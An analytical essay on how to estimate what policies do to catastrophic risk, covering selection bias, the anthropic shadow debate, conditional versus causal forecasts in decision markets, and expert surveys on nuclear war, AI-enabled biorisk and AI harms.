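Suppose a country has two serious near misses a year on average, and the number varies only by chance. Its government creates a new regulator after any year with five or more. Those years will have 5.4 near misses on average, and the following years will have two. Near misses will therefore fall by 63% on average even if the regulator does nothing. Data from 1,000 such countries wouldn't help, because they would only make the misleading 63% estimate more precise.

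She could avoid this mistake by ignoring the year that prompted the reform and using a longer earlier period. But if the government acted because the danger was really growing, she would then underestimate the reform's effect. Suppose the risk of a catastrophe was 1% a year and was about to rise to 2%, and a new regulator kept it at 1%. The regulator halved the risk, yet a comparison of the years before and after would show no effect.

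Comparing treaty members with non-members over the same period can also mislead, because the countries that join are the ones willing to accept the treaty's rules. Suppose cautious countries, each with a 0.2% yearly risk of causing an AI accident, sign a treaty, and reckless ones, each with a 1% risk, refuse. Each member will have a fifth of a non-member's risk even if the treaty changes nobody's behaviour. The bias may run the other way for peacekeeping, since the UN might send troops where fighting is most likely to resume. Peacekeepers could then seem to make wars more likely even while preventing some.

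### Disasters that leave no historians

Historians can't record a catastrophe that killed everyone. In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue that people who estimate risks from past frequencies will therefore underestimate the chance of disasters that destroy all observers, such as the largest asteroid impacts and volcanic eruptions. This bias doesn't affect the records of reactor accidents or past wars, because many people survived to count them.

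In their main example, each period has a 50% chance of a huge eruption, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving each eruption. A period therefore has a 50% chance of no eruption, a 5% chance of one that people survive and a 45% chance of extinction. Survivors will find eruptions in about one in 11 of their past periods (5/55), although the true rate of 50% is 5.5 times as high.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts this arithmetic but denies that survivors should multiply the frequency they observe by 5.5. The calculation predicts that frequency from a known rate, but survivors have to infer the rate from the frequency.

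Suppose humanity has a 10% chance of surviving any eruption, and a geologist who finds one eruption in the past 11 periods wants to know whether the chance of an eruption per period is 1/2 or 1/11. Among worlds in which humanity survived, her record is 3.9 times as likely if the chance is 1/2. But humanity is 281 times as likely to survive all 11 periods if the chance is 1/11. Together, these results favour 1/11 by 281/3.9, or about 72 to 1. She would get the same answer if she ignored the danger of extinction, because the 10% chance of surviving the one eruption is the same under both hypotheses and cancels out.

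The dispute is whether the geologist can use humanity's survival as evidence when she could not have observed anything else. Thomas asks us to imagine a Martian who has watched Earth throughout. The Martian could have seen humanity die out, so its survival is evidence for him that eruptions are rare. The geologist can know everything he knows about Earth's history. The only difference is that she knows she is the human and he knows he is the Martian, which seems to have no bearing on how often volcanoes erupt.

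Thomas thinks people should set their probabilities equal to the known chances even when the outcome affects how many people will ever live, but he admits that this premise is controversial. Some philosophers start instead by imagining someone who doesn't know which person she is. Learning her identity can be evidence for a world with fewer people, because she was more likely to be that particular person in a small population than in a large one. This reasoning can change the probability that people give to extinction. Thomas thinks ordinary reasoning about chance shouldn't depend on such a strange starting point.

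The same disagreement arises over humanity's age. Our species has existed for about 200,000 years, which would be a million times more likely if the natural risk of extinction were 1 in 100 million a year than if it were 1 in 14,000. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall worried that a species might need much of that time to become capable of studying its past. If it needed all 200,000 years, any species able to study its past would find that it had survived that long, whatever the risk. Thomas replies that surviving long enough to study our past is itself evidence that the risk is low.

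He does accept that survival can bias a sample. In one of his examples, David seeks out ten people aged 100 who eat a Mediterranean diet, and notes that none of them has had a fatal heart attack. This is almost no evidence about the diet, because he chose people who had survived. If he had chosen them at random when they were young and they had all reached 100, it would have been good evidence. A researcher who studied safety rules only at companies still in business would make the same mistake, because she would leave out companies that had closed after a disaster.

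For AI, the two views would eventually lead to very different conclusions. Thomas would count 457 quiet years as evidence that the risk of extinction was low, while Ćirković and colleagues would have "no confidence in historically based probability estimates" for an event that was certain to kill everyone. After ten quiet years the disagreement hardly matters, because counting all ten would change the odds between a 0.5% risk and a 1% risk by a factor of only 1.05.

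## Does a forecast conditional on a policy show what the policy would cause?

Treaty members can have fewer accidents than non-members simply because cautious countries are the ones that join. Forecasts about a treaty that nobody has signed can mislead in the same way. In a conditional forecast, the forecaster imagines learning that governments have adopted a treaty on AI, and estimates how likely a catastrophe would then be. She would infer something from that news about the treaty's effects, but also about why governments wanted a treaty.

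The causal effect of a treaty is the difference in risk between the world with it and the same world without it. To estimate this, a forecaster must imagine governments adopting the treaty while everything before the decision stays the same. Statisticians write P(catastrophe | treaty) for the risk if we learn that there is a treaty, and P(catastrophe | do(treaty)) for the risk if we adopt one.

### A treaty that looks harmful

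Suppose a treaty halves the risk of catastrophe whether the world is dangerous or calm, but governments are much more likely to adopt it when the world is dangerous.

| State of the world | Chance of this state | Chance of a treaty | Risk without it | Risk with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 30% | 60% | 10% | 5% |
| Calm | 70% | 10% | 1% | 0.5% |

There is an 18% chance that the world is dangerous and has a treaty (0.3 × 0.6), and a 7% chance that it is calm and has one. A forecaster who learns only that there is a treaty should therefore be 72% sure that the world is dangerous (18/25). Her forecast of catastrophe is 0.72 × 5% + 0.28 × 0.5%, or 3.7%. If she learns instead that there is no treaty, she should be 16% sure that the world is dangerous, and her forecast is 0.16 × 10% + 0.84 × 1%, or 2.4%.

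Judging by these two forecasts, the treaty makes a catastrophe about one and a half times as likely. But if someone imposed it from outside, whatever the state of the world, it would cut the risk from 3.7% (0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 1%) to 1.85%. (It is a coincidence that 3.7% appears in both comparisons.)

Both conditional forecasts are correct. Across thousands of such worlds, a catastrophe would occur in 3.7% of those with a treaty and 2.4% of those without one, so the forecaster would be perfectly calibrated. An excellent record on conditional forecasts is therefore no evidence that someone can estimate what a policy causes.

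The bias can also make a treaty look more effective than it is. If the governments that sign it are also the ones that spend most on safety research, the benefits of the research will appear to come from the treaty.

### Called-off bets

In 1999 Hanson proposed decision markets, which use conditional forecasts to choose between policies. Traders bet on an outcome in two markets, one that counts only if the government adopts a policy and one that counts only if it doesn't. Hanson's *Futarchy* applies the idea to a whole system of government. Voters would define national welfare, and the government would adopt a policy if traders' bets implied that welfare would be higher with it than without it.

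In the treaty example, a trader might pay 3.7 cents for a contract that pays a dollar if governments adopt the treaty and a catastrophe follows. If they don't adopt it, the exchange has to cancel the bet and return her 3.7 cents, because nobody can observe how often catastrophes would have followed a treaty they didn't adopt.

An exchange can get the same price from contracts that it never cancels. Hanson's slides *Conditional Markets* use the example of whether moving troops would make war more likely. For the treaty, a contract that pays a dollar if there is both a treaty and a catastrophe would be worth 0.94 cents, and one that pays a dollar if there is a treaty would be worth 25 cents. Dividing the first price by the second gives 3.7%.

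Even without the payout and interest problems that distort prices for catastrophes, an official who compared the two conditional prices would advise against the treaty. In futarchy, the decision follows automatically from the prices, and Hanson and his critics disagree about whether that removes the bias.

### Paying for forecasts about the option nobody chose

Decision markets can also give forecasters a reason to lie. Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, imagine a manager who will hire whichever of two developers is more likely to finish a project on time. The exchange cancels all bets on the developer who isn't hired. The market forecasts are 60% for developer A and 80% for developer B. An expert agrees about B but thinks A's chance is 70%. If she only raises A's forecast to 70%, the manager hires B and she earns nothing for her correction. If she also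 lowers B's forecast to below 70%, the manager hires A, so she profits from having improved A's forecast and loses nothing on her false forecast for B.

Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010 that no scoring rule can prevent this if the decision-maker always picks the option that looks best. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) cites their result as a reason that making real decisions with such markets seems hard.

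Chen and colleagues proved that forecasters have a strict incentive to be honest about every option only if every option has some chance of being chosen. Suppose two experts disagree only about what would happen under an option that the government will certainly reject. Both would expect the same payment for any given report, so no payment rule can make honesty the single best choice for each of them.

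The chance of choosing an option can be very small, provided the payments make up for it. If the government has a 2% chance of rejecting the treaty, the organisers multiply the scores for forecasts about rejection by 50. Since 0.02 × 50 = 1, an expert's expected pay is the same as if the government could try both options and score both forecasts, so she gains nothing by steering the decision. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) compares this to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each exam. Students will prepare evenly for all the questions if any of them might be graded and the rarely graded ones count for proportionally more.

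The method gets more expensive as an option's chance of being chosen shrinks. If an honest forecast would normally earn up to $10,000, the organisers might have to pay $1 million for an option with a 1% chance and $10 million for one with a 0.1% chance. The decision-maker must also sometimes choose an option that looks worse. As Chen and colleagues admit, nobody will believe that a manager would hire the slower developer because of a random draw. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) points out that forecasters don't need to know the exact chances, but they do have to trust that every option could be chosen.

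### Asking only for a recommendation

A government can avoid randomising if it is willing to learn only which option a single expert recommends. Chen and colleagues show that it can do this by paying her according to the outcome. For example, a company choosing between solar and wind power could offer the expert a share of the profit. Her interests would then match the company's, so it could follow her advice every time.

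In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer study payments that reward an expert for honestly recommending an option and honestly forecasting its outcome. One way to get both is to offer her shares at many different prices, each paying a dollar if no catastrophe happens. She will buy every share priced below her estimate of the chance of safety, so her purchases reveal that estimate. She also expects to profit most if the government takes the option she thinks safest, so she will recommend it.

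This method avoids the error in the treaty example. The government acts on the expert's advice, so she learns nothing new about the danger from its decision. If she knows only the probabilities in the table, a share is worth 98.15 cents to her with the treaty and 96.3 cents without it, so she will recommend the treaty.

But the government doesn't learn how much the treaty reduces the risk. The expert has no reason to be truthful about the risk under the option she rejected, so she could recommend the treaty whether it halves the risk or reduces it by a hundredth. The government would want to know the size of the reduction, because treaties also have drawbacks. Two cents a share is also a weak incentive to study the question carefully, and she might wait decades for the money.

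With more than one forecaster, competition can replace the random draw. In *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), each forecaster's gain is another's loss, and the decision-maker judges each option by its most favourable forecast. A forecaster can't get the best option rejected by giving it an unfavourable forecast, because a rival's more favourable one will still count. The paper proves that in equilibrium the decision-maker picks the best option without randomising. Here too, only the forecasts for the chosen option can be checked against outcomes.

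### Hanson and his critics

Critics of futarchy argue that even if incentives lead traders to report what they believe, their forecasts would show what to expect if a policy is adopted rather than what the policy would cause. *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, a 2015 post, gives an example in which a society that follows its markets makes the wrong decision. A confounder is something that affects both the policy and the outcome, like the state of the world in the treaty example. Dynomight's *Prediction market does not imply causation* compares conditional markets to observational studies, which have the same weakness.

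*Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, by the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight, gives the example of a market on nuclear war, conditional on President Trump sending US forces to enforce a no-fly zone over Ukraine. Traders would consider the danger of American and Russian forces fighting each other. But they would also reason that a president who did this was in an aggressive mood and might do other dangerous things. The price would reflect both, so nobody could tell from it how much risk the no-fly zone itself would add.

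Hanson has discussed this problem since 1999 and calls it decision selection bias. He accepts that conditional and causal estimates can differ. In *Decision Selection Bias* he gives an example in which market prices favor keeping a chief executive whom the company should dismiss, though he thinks such cases are rare. He mainly argues that the bias arises only when the decision depends on information that the prices don't contain. His remedy is to let the market decide, or to let the decision-makers trade, and to announce clearly when the decision is about to be made.

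This would work in the treaty example. Suppose diplomats know whether the world is dangerous and traders don't. If the diplomats trade on what they know, prices in a dangerous world will move to 5% with the treaty and 10% without it, and prices in a calm world will move to 0.5% and 1%. The treaty appears to halve the risk in both cases, and traders no longer learn anything new from its adoption.

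Dynomight replied with an example in which the market does decide. Traders bet on two coins, and the organisers flip only the one with the higher price. A contract pays a dollar if its coin lands heads, and is refunded if its coin isn't flipped. Coin A has a 60% chance of landing heads. Coin B has a 59% chance of being a coin that always lands heads, and otherwise it always lands tails. Traders will learn which it is before the market closes. Someone who buys a B contract for 90 cents can't lose, because if B turns out to be the tails coin, its price collapses, the organisers flip A, and she gets her money back. The same is true at any price below a dollar, even though B is slightly less likely than A to land heads.

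Bolton Bailey ran this as a real market, and traders bid B far above A. By the close, when everyone knew what B was, the right coin had the higher price. Dynomight then described a version in which the bias would last until the end. Each day there is a 1 in 30 chance that the market closes at once and a 1 in 30 chance that traders learn what B is. A buyer risks having B flipped before anyone knows what it is, which lowers its fair price to about 74 cents. That is still well above A's 60 cents, so the organisers will flip the worse coin if the market closes first.

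In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson agrees that both sets of prices are badly biased. He says that in both cases information arrives after the prices are set but before the decision is made, and that organisers should avoid this order. If they don't know when they will want to decide, they can hold a new market just before each possible decision, with "wait" as a third option.

*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* argues that letting the market decide doesn't help, because traders hide information from each other. Its bailout example is close to the treaty case. Suppose a stimulus package would soften an economic crisis, but nobody knows whether one is coming. If traders think the market will approve the package only when other traders have seen signs of trouble, they will expect bad times whenever it is approved. The price conditional on approval then falls, so the market may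 reject a package that would have helped.

That essay also claims that the bias is worst when information is scattered among many people, which is when a market should be most useful. It admits that its evidence from real markets is thin. In the mid-2000s Ford ran internal markets on whether particular car features would interest customers if the company tested them. Features whose contracts traded at low or middling prices did much worse than those prices implied. Traders may have reasoned that Ford would test an odd feature only if it had promise. But they may also have been too optimistic, as buyers of cheap contracts often are.

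The two sides mostly disagree about how much of what people know the price will reflect when the decision is made. Hanson's conditions seem achievable for a company board that votes on a fixed date and lets its managers trade, but they would be much harder to meet for an AI treaty. The relevant intelligence would be secret, officials who traded on it would probably be breaking the law, and parliaments would ratify the treaty at different times over several years, during which the danger could change.

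### Rewording the question

The easiest remedy is to ask about the intervention directly. A survey can ask, "What would the risk be if governments adopted the treaty for reasons unrelated to the danger?" instead of "What is the risk if governments adopt the treaty?" Someone who understood the example would answer 1.85% to the reworded question, and 3.7% to the same question without the treaty.

The question needs more detail than this, because a treaty that countries sign for unrelated reasons might also be one that they don't bother to obey. Forecasters could imagine that ratification depended on a single vote in one legislature, and compare the world where it passed with the world where it failed. The danger before the vote should be about the same in both.

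An exchange can't offer a question about what a policy would cause as an ordinary contract, because no outcome can settle it both for the world with the policy and for the world without it. The forecaster also has to do the causal reasoning herself, and the question's wording only makes clear that she should.

### Comparing like with like

Forecasters can also give separate forecasts for each state of the world. In the example, they would say 5% with the treaty and 10% without it if the world is dangerous, and 0.5% and 1% if it is calm. Weighting these by the 30% chance of a dangerous world and the 70% chance of a calm one gives 1.85% with the treaty and 3.7% without it, which is the correct comparison.

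This depends on knowing which state the world is in. Suppose governments know the truth, but everyone else has only a public index of AI danger that is right 80% of the time. If we compare worlds with the same reading and average over the readings, the risk is 3.2% with the treaty and 2.7% without it, so the treaty still looks harmful. If the index is right 95% of the time, the risk is 2.3% with the treaty and 3.3% without it. The treaty then seems to reduce the risk by 31%, but the true reduction is 50%.

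The index also has to be measured before the decision. If the treaty works by reducing the number of dangerous AI systems, comparing worlds that have the same number of them in 2035 would hide the benefit. Each added condition also makes the exchange more likely to cancel a given bet. In the example, a bet conditional on both danger and a treaty has only an 18% chance of counting.

### Rolling dice

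If a random draw decides whether to adopt a policy, the decision gives no information about the danger, and the conditional and causal forecasts are the same. Hanson thinks occasionally rejecting a good change does less harm than making a bad one, so he suggests that a futarchy should randomly reject about 5% of the changes it would otherwise accept.

A reader of his post asked whether the market would need to be conditional on the decision having been random. The treaty example suggests that it would. If governments randomly reject 5% of the treaties they would have adopted, the risk across all worlds without a treaty rises only from 2.4% to 2.5%. The risk with the treaty is 3.7%, so the treaty still looks harmful. But a market that counts only when a decision to adopt is randomly overturned would put the risk without the treaty at 7.5%. Traders would then see that the treaty roughly halves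 the risk in worlds where governments want it. Such a market would count only about 1% of the time.

Deciding a small share of cases by coin toss has the same weakness. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* shows that tossing a coin in 5% of cases reduces the confounding by only about 5%. In the treaty example, governments would have to toss a coin about 35% of the time before the treaty stopped looking harmful.

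Counting only the bets on random decisions avoids that, but makes manipulation cheap. In the essay's example, the bets count 1% of the time, and officials follow the market's prices in 80% of the other cases. A company that wants a particular decision can push up the price, knowing that its bets will usually be cancelled. It would lose its stake only 0.5% of the time, so it could afford to stake up to about 158 times what the decision was worth to it. An honest trader on the other side would also be paid only 0.5% of the time. An exchange could help honest traders by running many such markets at once, announcing that only one will count, and letting traders use the same money in every market.

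### What is left for a single treaty

Governments are unlikely to let a random draw decide whether they join a treaty on AI. In the example, a 5% chance of rejecting the treaty after deciding to adopt it would add about 0.2 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe, and parliaments would probably object even more to leaving the decision to chance. With a single random draw, the conditional forecasts would estimate what the treaty would cause, but they would be no easier to test.

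Smaller decisions within the treaty, however, could be randomized. An inspectorate that can't visit every AI company could choose by lottery which ones to visit. Suppose the chance of a serious incident in a year is 20% for a company without inspections and 10% for one with them. By the earlier formula for comparing two regimes, researchers would need about 200 company-years in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 100 companies in each group, that would take two years. Researchers would learn how inspections affect incidents, though uninspected companies might also take more care because they could be next. They would still have to guess how much a drop in incidents would reduce the risk of a catastrophe.

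For the treaty as a whole, governments can ask forecasters what imposing it would do, with separate forecasts for dangerous and calm worlds. If forecasters say the treaty would halve the risk in both, they can't be mistaking the danger that led to the treaty for its effect. Governments can also publish as much as possible of what they know about the danger before they decide, which would achieve part of what Hanson wanted from insider trading.

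## What have experts forecast about policies and catastrophes?

Researchers have asked large groups of people how much particular policies would reduce the risk of a catastrophe. The most detailed answers are about nuclear war. For *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) surveyed 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters and asked for the probability that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period by 2045, a century after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

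The median answer was 5% among experts, 1% among superforecasters, and 10% in a sample of 401 members of the US public. People also disagreed within each group. The middle half of the experts' answers ran from 1% to 18.5%, and the middle half of the superforecasters' from 0.15% to 2.3%.

### Six policies against nuclear war

In a second survey, the same people estimated how policies would change the risk. Everyone answered questions about six general policies. One was a secure communications network that would let the leaders of all nuclear-armed states talk in a crisis, even after a cyberattack or damage to cables. Another was a "failsafe review", in which each of these states looks for ways a false alarm, technical fault or human error could lead to a launch, and plans how to prevent such a launch.

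Williams and colleagues told participants to count only what a policy would cause and ignore what its adoption might reveal about relations between governments. The table shows the median reductions in risk.

| Policy | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis communications network | 25% | 15% |
| Failsafe reviews | 20% | 10% |
| Risk assessment of AI in nuclear command systems, and a moratorium on high-risk uses | 20% | 7% |
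| All nuclear-armed states ratify the treaty banning nuclear tests | 10% | 5% |
| The US president loses sole authority to order a launch | 10% | 3% |
| A treaty ends production of material for weapons | 9% | 3% |
| All six together | 50% | 42% |

Supporters of the crisis network often mentioned the Cuban Missile Crisis, when the two sides had trouble communicating. Sceptics replied that some states have ignored the hotlines they already have, and that a hostile government could use a new one to spread false information. Critics of failsafe reviews said accidents are a small part of the danger and governments already review their own systems. The proposal about the US president was the most divisive. About 8% of experts and 11% of superforecasters thought it would increase the risk, because it could slow the US response in a crisis and make deterrence less credible.

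The groups differ much more on how many percentage points of risk a policy would remove. For the crisis network, the median forecast was a reduction of 0.85 points among experts and 0.1 points among superforecasters. For all six policies, it was 2 points among experts and 0.3 points among superforecasters.

Participants also estimated the chance that governments would set up the network, with and without $500 million for a nonprofit working towards it. The experts' median estimate was 15% without the money and 25% with it, and the superforecasters' was 10% without and 18% with. We can estimate the donation's effect by multiplying each increase by the same group's estimate of how much the network would reduce risk. The donation would lower the chance of a catastrophe by about 0.085 percentage points on the experts' figures and 0.008 on the superforecasters', a tenfold difference. Williams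 and colleagues warn against using their results to calculate cost-effectiveness, partly because a nuclear war could kill far more than 10 million people and preventing the worst wars may account for most of a policy's value.

Participants typically spent nine hours on the two surveys, but some of their answers contradicted each other. In the first survey, participants gave the risk of catastrophe if certain events happened by 2030 and if those events didn't happen. A few said the risk would fall whether or not an event happened, which is impossible. Williams and colleagues removed such answers, along with those that conflicted with a participant's written reasons. They removed fewer than 5% of the forecasts, but 50 of the 151 participants had at least one removed.

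### Could predicting colleagues show who was right?

Williams and colleagues also used reciprocal scoring, asking each participant to predict the experts' median forecasts for a nuclear catastrophe and for five questions that will resolve in 2030. Superforecasters predicted the experts' median on catastrophe more accurately than the experts themselves did, but experts were more accurate on the shorter-run questions.

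The third of experts who were worst at predicting the group's median forecast for catastrophe gave a median of 25% themselves, compared with 2% for the best third. As with the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, this could happen whatever the true risk is if people assume that their colleagues think much as they do, so the scores don't necessarily count against the most worried experts.

On the shorter-run questions, by contrast, experts who predicted their colleagues well tended to give higher probabilities of catastrophe. Neither score was significantly correlated with how effective people thought the policies would be, so reciprocal scoring gives no reason to prefer the 25% reduction to the 15% one.

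Experts with more years of experience expected less from the policies, perhaps because they had seen similar proposals fail or had become cynical. Age and experience made no significant difference to forecasts of the catastrophe itself.

The choice of respondents and policies also limits what the medians represent. The survey was only in English and reached very few people from Russia, China or the Korean Peninsula, whose governments would have to take part in a crisis network. Most of the experts worked at universities and think tanks. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their list of policies leaned towards reducing nuclear forces, while some specialists believe stronger arsenals would make war less likely.

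### From 25 deaths to a nuclear attack

Participants in that study could judge the risk of nuclear catastrophe as a whole, whereas *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (Kwong, Bartoux and Acton, 2025) divided the path to nuclear war into steps. The researchers, who work at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, held three one-day workshops in 2024 on US conflicts with North Korea, Russia and China. The 36 people who completed the exercise included nuclear specialists, country specialists and skilled forecasters.

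Each workshop considered four imaginary crises in 2029 that had already killed 25 people. The crises could escalate through a series of thresholds: another 100 deaths, the adversary putting its nuclear forces on alert, the adversary using a nuclear weapon in the region, the United States using one, and so on up to a nuclear attack on a US state. Participants estimated the chance of moving from each stage to the next, and could add routes that skipped some thresholds. They discussed their reasons but not their numbers, so that nobody's estimate would influence the others.

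Kwong and colleagues found "an extraordinary level of uncertainty" in the results. They also cite a case from March 2022, in which eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance of dying from a Russian nuclear weapon in London during the following month. The highest estimate was 0.02%, four million times the lowest.

Dividing a forecast into steps can easily produce such gaps. If one forecaster gives each of six successive steps a 50% chance and another gives each 20%, their chances for the whole sequence are 1.6% and 0.0064%, a roughly 240-fold difference. But Kwong and colleagues attribute the gaps less to the method than to real disagreements about which routes to nuclear war are most likely and whether the cause of a crisis still matters once it escalates. To a lesser extent, participants disagreed about whether anyone could control a war after the first nuclear weapon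 had been used.

The definition of nuclear use was also very broad. It covered any detonation outside a state's own territory, including a test over the sea, and participants thought a test or demonstration was the most likely way to meet it. A high probability for this step therefore doesn't imply a high probability of an attack on a city.

Despite the disagreement, Kwong and colleagues suggest that governments do more to prevent nuclear alerts and to reduce the pressure to escalate after the first nuclear use. They say both goals are generally neglected.

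Forecasters can give this kind of advice without agreeing on the level of risk. If a policy halves the chance of one step that every route passes through, the first forecaster's risk falls from 1.6% to 0.8% and the second's from 0.0064% to 0.0032%. Both would give the policy a relative risk of 0.5, although they differ 240-fold about the danger. However, they need to agree on the routes. Someone who thinks half the risk comes from attacks without a prior alert would expect a policy that halves the chance of an alert to reduce the total risk by only a quarter. The participants disagreed about routes, so the workshops are better evidence for looking harder at these two areas than for any estimate of how much a policy would achieve.

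### Chatbots and epidemics

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked about a danger from AI itself in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. They asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters to estimate the chance that people would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%.

The experts then considered 13 scenarios in which language models had become more capable. In one, AI matched the best of several teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The median forecast of an epidemic in that scenario was 1.5%, five times the baseline. Most participants didn't expect AI to reach this level until after 2030. But the researchers ran the test with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and found that OpenAI's o3 model had reached that level by April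 2025.

Taken literally, the experts' answers imply that they should now put the risk for 2028 at about 1.5%, but we don't know whether they would. In the survey about the laboratory trial of chatbots, a group of 77 forecasters gave a median of 0.3% for a similar outbreak in the same year. This is a weak test of what the experts would now say, because the groups and questions differed and some of the 77 may not have known about o3's result.

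A forecaster might also reasonably raise her estimate by less than she had said she would. If she thought such a result was unlikely before 2030, she may have imagined it happening in a world where AI was advancing much faster in every way, including ways that help attackers. If the result then arrived without those other advances, she would have less reason to worry than she had expected.

The survey in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* also covered safeguards. In a scenario where AI had enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus, the median expert put the yearly risk of an epidemic at 1.25%, but at 0.4% if two safeguards were in place.

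One safeguard was for AI companies to keep their most advanced models proprietary and prevent "jailbreaks" (ways of getting a model to ignore its restrictions). The other was for major economies to legally require companies that sell synthetic DNA and similar material to check their customers and orders.

Together these measures reduced the forecast by 68% and removed nearly nine-tenths of the increase that AI had caused. The combined figure does not show how much each measure contributes, which a legislature that could pass only one would want to know. It could come from two measures that each cut the risk by about 43%, or from one that accounted for nearly all of the reduction and another that had almost no effect.

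### Twenty-four risks from AI

The largest of these surveys, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), covered many more kinds of harm. Saeri, Graham and colleagues questioned 272 AI experts between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Of these experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

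The survey divided the dangers of AI into 24 risks, such as fraud, unemployment and cyberattacks. For each risk, experts distributed 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, that it could cause over the next five years. They rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters.

They did this for two futures. In "business as usual", organisations and governments continue what they are doing but add no new measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce those risks. The survey didn't specify these efforts. Saeri and colleagues kept the description short to avoid influencing the answers, and acknowledge that experts may have imagined different sets of policies.

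Under business as usual, the average probability of a catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With pragmatic mitigations, it stayed above 10% for five: the first three in the table, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). No risk fell below 5%. The table shows some of the largest changes.

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 21.5% | 12% |
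| AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI systems whose goals conflict with people's | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition that leads developers to release unsafe systems | 16.6% | 7% |

### Is a catastrophe 89% likely?

If the 24 risks were independent, these numbers would imply about an 89% chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030. This calculation uses exactly 10% for 18 of the risks and 5% for the other six, so the chance of avoiding all of them is 0.9¹⁸ × 0.95⁶, or about 11%. Using the larger figures in the table would make the chance of a catastrophe higher. With pragmatic mitigations, it would still be about 80%.

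Saeri and colleagues reject this reading. They didn't ask for the chance of at least one catastrophe, and they note that catastrophes are likely to be correlated. They are right that 89% doesn't follow from their results. Coherence requires only that the chance of at least one catastrophe be at least 21.5%, the largest single estimate.

But the risks would have to be strongly correlated to bring the total down that far. The expected number of risks that turn catastrophic is at least 18 × 0.1 + 6 × 0.05 = 2.1, however strongly they are correlated. If the chance of any catastrophe were only 21.5%, about ten of the 24 risks would have to turn catastrophic, on average, whenever one did.

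Some overlap of this kind is plausible because one event can fall into several categories. Saeri and colleagues say that an AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon could belong under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. An attack with that weapon might also count as a failure of government oversight, a result of competition between developers and a weakness in the system's security. If every catastrophe counted under six categories, the expected number would be 0.35, and the chance of at least one would be about 30%. It is harder to see how the same event could also account for the estimates for environmental harm and unemployment.

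The definition of "catastrophic" also helps explain the high numbers. It covers more than a million deaths, but also losses of over $100 billion, which is less than a thousandth of annual world output. Other examples on the scale include power failures across several countries and a global inability to tell fact from fiction. An expert could reach the financial threshold by adding up five years of losses from AI-enabled fraud, without imagining any single disaster.

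By contrast, a catastrophe in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament meant more than about 800 million deaths. Saeri and colleagues say that estimates of an AI catastrophe by 2030 in tournaments of that kind ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%. Those figures are consistent with the Delphi results, since a $100 billion loss can easily be 50 times as likely as 800 million deaths. A reader who sees "catastrophe" in both places could mistakenly think that experts had become 50 times more worried.

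The format may have raised the estimates too. Someone who has no idea how to divide 100 points among five boxes might put 20 in each, and so report a 20% chance of catastrophe. An expert who thinks the true chance is 1 in 10,000 has to enter 0.01 in the last box or leave it empty. This could help explain why none of the 24 risks got an estimate below 5%, not even toxic content or systems that work less well for some groups of people. The risk concerning the welfare of AI systems also got at least 5%, although the scale had no category for harm to AI systems and several experts said their ratings reflected confusion about the question.

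The coherence check is also limited because different people rated different risks, and specialists in a danger may worry about it more than their colleagues do. Only 34 people rated environmental harm, one of the five risks that stayed above 10%. Combining specialists' ratings could therefore produce a total that none of them would accept. Asking each participant for the chance of at least one AI catastrophe from any cause would show how close their own estimates are to the 89%.

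Saeri and colleagues argue that many risk management frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable, and they call for urgent action. The frameworks they cite include guidelines for dams, whose engineers can estimate the chance of failure partly from the record of other dams. Yet Saeri and colleagues describe their own figures as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies. Urgent action may well be justified, but a threshold designed for estimates like those of dam engineers can't settle the question when it is applied to summaries of belief.

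### Why do so many answers come out near a half?

In the nuclear study, the experts' estimate of the risk was five times the superforecasters', yet both groups thought six policies would cut it by roughly half. This raises the question of how people who disagree about the size of a risk can agree on what fraction of it a policy would remove. The Delphi experts expected pragmatic mitigations to cut the risks in the table by 39% to 58%.

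Part of the agreement comes from how it is measured. Experts expected the policy on AI in nuclear command systems to reduce the risk by 20% and superforecasters by 7%, an almost threefold difference that looks small when expressed as relative risks of 0.8 and 0.93. Most people who think a policy helps a little will give a relative risk between 0.5 and 1, so their answers can't be very far apart, whereas probabilities of catastrophe can differ a thousandfold.

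Some evidence suggests that the answers reflect knowledge. Both groups ranked the policies in nearly the same order. Many experts also said that a policy would do nothing, including 39% for the test-ban treaty and 42% for the treaty on weapons material. Answers about events varied widely. Both groups' medians showed no change in risk after an accidental nuclear explosion, roughly a doubling after a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, and a tripling after a nuclear attack by a government that wrongly believed it was under attack. As in the example of the six steps, people can agree on how a danger develops but disagree on how likely it is to start.

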